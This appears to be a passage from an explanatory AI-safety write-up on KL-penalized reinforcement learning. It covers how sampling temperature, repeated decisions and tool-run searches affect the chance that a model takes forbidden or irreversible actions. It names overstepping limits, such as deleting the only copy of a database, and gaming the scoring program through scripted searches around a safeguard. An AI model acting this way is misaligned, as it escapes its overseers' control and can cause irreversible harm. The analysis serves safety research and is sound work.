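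In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter questioned the paper's goal, objecting that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what they couldn't do themselves. Another replied that whoever can extrapolate rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behavior too. The first wasn't convinced, arguing that a cure for malaria is easy to recognize as good even if the steps toward it look nothing like what a person would do. Cohen and colleagues concede much of this. They expect their approach to perform somewhat above human level and say it may limit anything beyond that.

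### Sampling after training

Users rarely sample from a trained policy's unmodified distribution. Most systems have a temperature setting, T, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. For a choice between two tokens, this divides the log-odds by T.

| Trained probability | T = 0.5 | T = 0.1 | Limit as T → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | about 10⁻²⁰ | 0 |
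| 40% | 30.8% | 1.7% | 0 |
| 60% | 69.2% | 98.3% | 100% |
| 99% | 99.99% | almost 100% | 100% |

Sampling at a low temperature makes an action rarer if its odds are below even and nearly certain if they are above. As the temperature approaches zero, the action's probability no longer rises smoothly with reward but jumps at the reward gain that brings its odds to even. With more than two options, the most likely one becomes nearly certain even if its probability was below one half before the temperature was lowered.

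Lowering the temperature over whole responses can make a less likely plan more common. Mittal and colleagues note that this differs from lowering the temperature token by token. Suppose the first token commits the model to a permitted plan 60% of the time and a forbidden one 40%. The permitted plan has ten equally likely wordings and the forbidden plan has only one. At T = 0.5, token-by-token sampling chooses the forbidden plan 31% of the time. Sharpening the distribution over whole responses by the same amount would choose it 82% of the time, because its single wording is more likely than any one wording of the permitted plan.

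Sampling settings also affect what a model can learn. DeepSeek lowered the temperature to 0.7 in the second reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 because higher settings produced incoherent text. In a two-way choice, an option with a 1% probability at temperature 1 is sampled only 0.14% of the time at 0.7, so training has fewer chances to reward it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* excludes the least likely tokens from both sampling and the training update.

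Repetition works in the other direction. If an action has probability p in each of n independent decisions, it happens at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At p = 1%, the chance of at least one occurrence in n = 100 decisions is 63%. A reward gain equal to β raises p to 2.67% and that chance to 93%. Sampling at T = 0.5 instead lowers p from 1% to 0.01%, and the chance over 100 decisions falls to about 1%. For an action that can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a database, the chance of even one occurrence over the whole deployment matters more than the rate per decision.

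Many decisions aren't independent. If a model always breaks a rule in 1% of situations and never in the others, then the chance that it breaks the rule during 100 decisions in one situation is still only 1%. The silent teacher illustrates the opposite case, in which one unusual action makes the next more likely.

### Outputs and the search behind them

The penalty depends only on the probabilities of outputs. Two networks with the same output probabilities get the same penalty, even if only one works out its answers by searching for ways around a safeguard. Written reasoning is part of the output, so it counts toward the penalty, but only through the probabilities of its words.

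A commenter on *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a LessWrong question, suspects that the penalty mostly keeps individual sentences natural and does little to restrain long-term plans, so a model could still write pages of good prose that lead naturally to cheating. This understates the effect of a penalty on whole responses, which also penalizes an unlikely change of plan. But a single decision with a 1% reference probability adds at most 4.6 nats to the KL divergence, so it could easily become common under a small β or a token-level penalty. The question's author would prefer to limit changes in outcomes rather than actions, since an ordinary-looking action can have an extraordinary result.

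An agent with tools can also run the search outside the network. Suppose the reference would generate a certain forbidden plan by itself once in a million attempts, so the plan's threshold is 1.38 at β = 0.1. But in 20% of attempts, the reference writes a script to test many plans against the scoring program, and in 90% of those cases it carries out the script's top result. If the forbidden plan scores highest, the script finds it. The script's output adds nothing to the divergence because it comes from the environment. The reference therefore already carries out the plan 18% of the time, and the threshold falls to 0.15.
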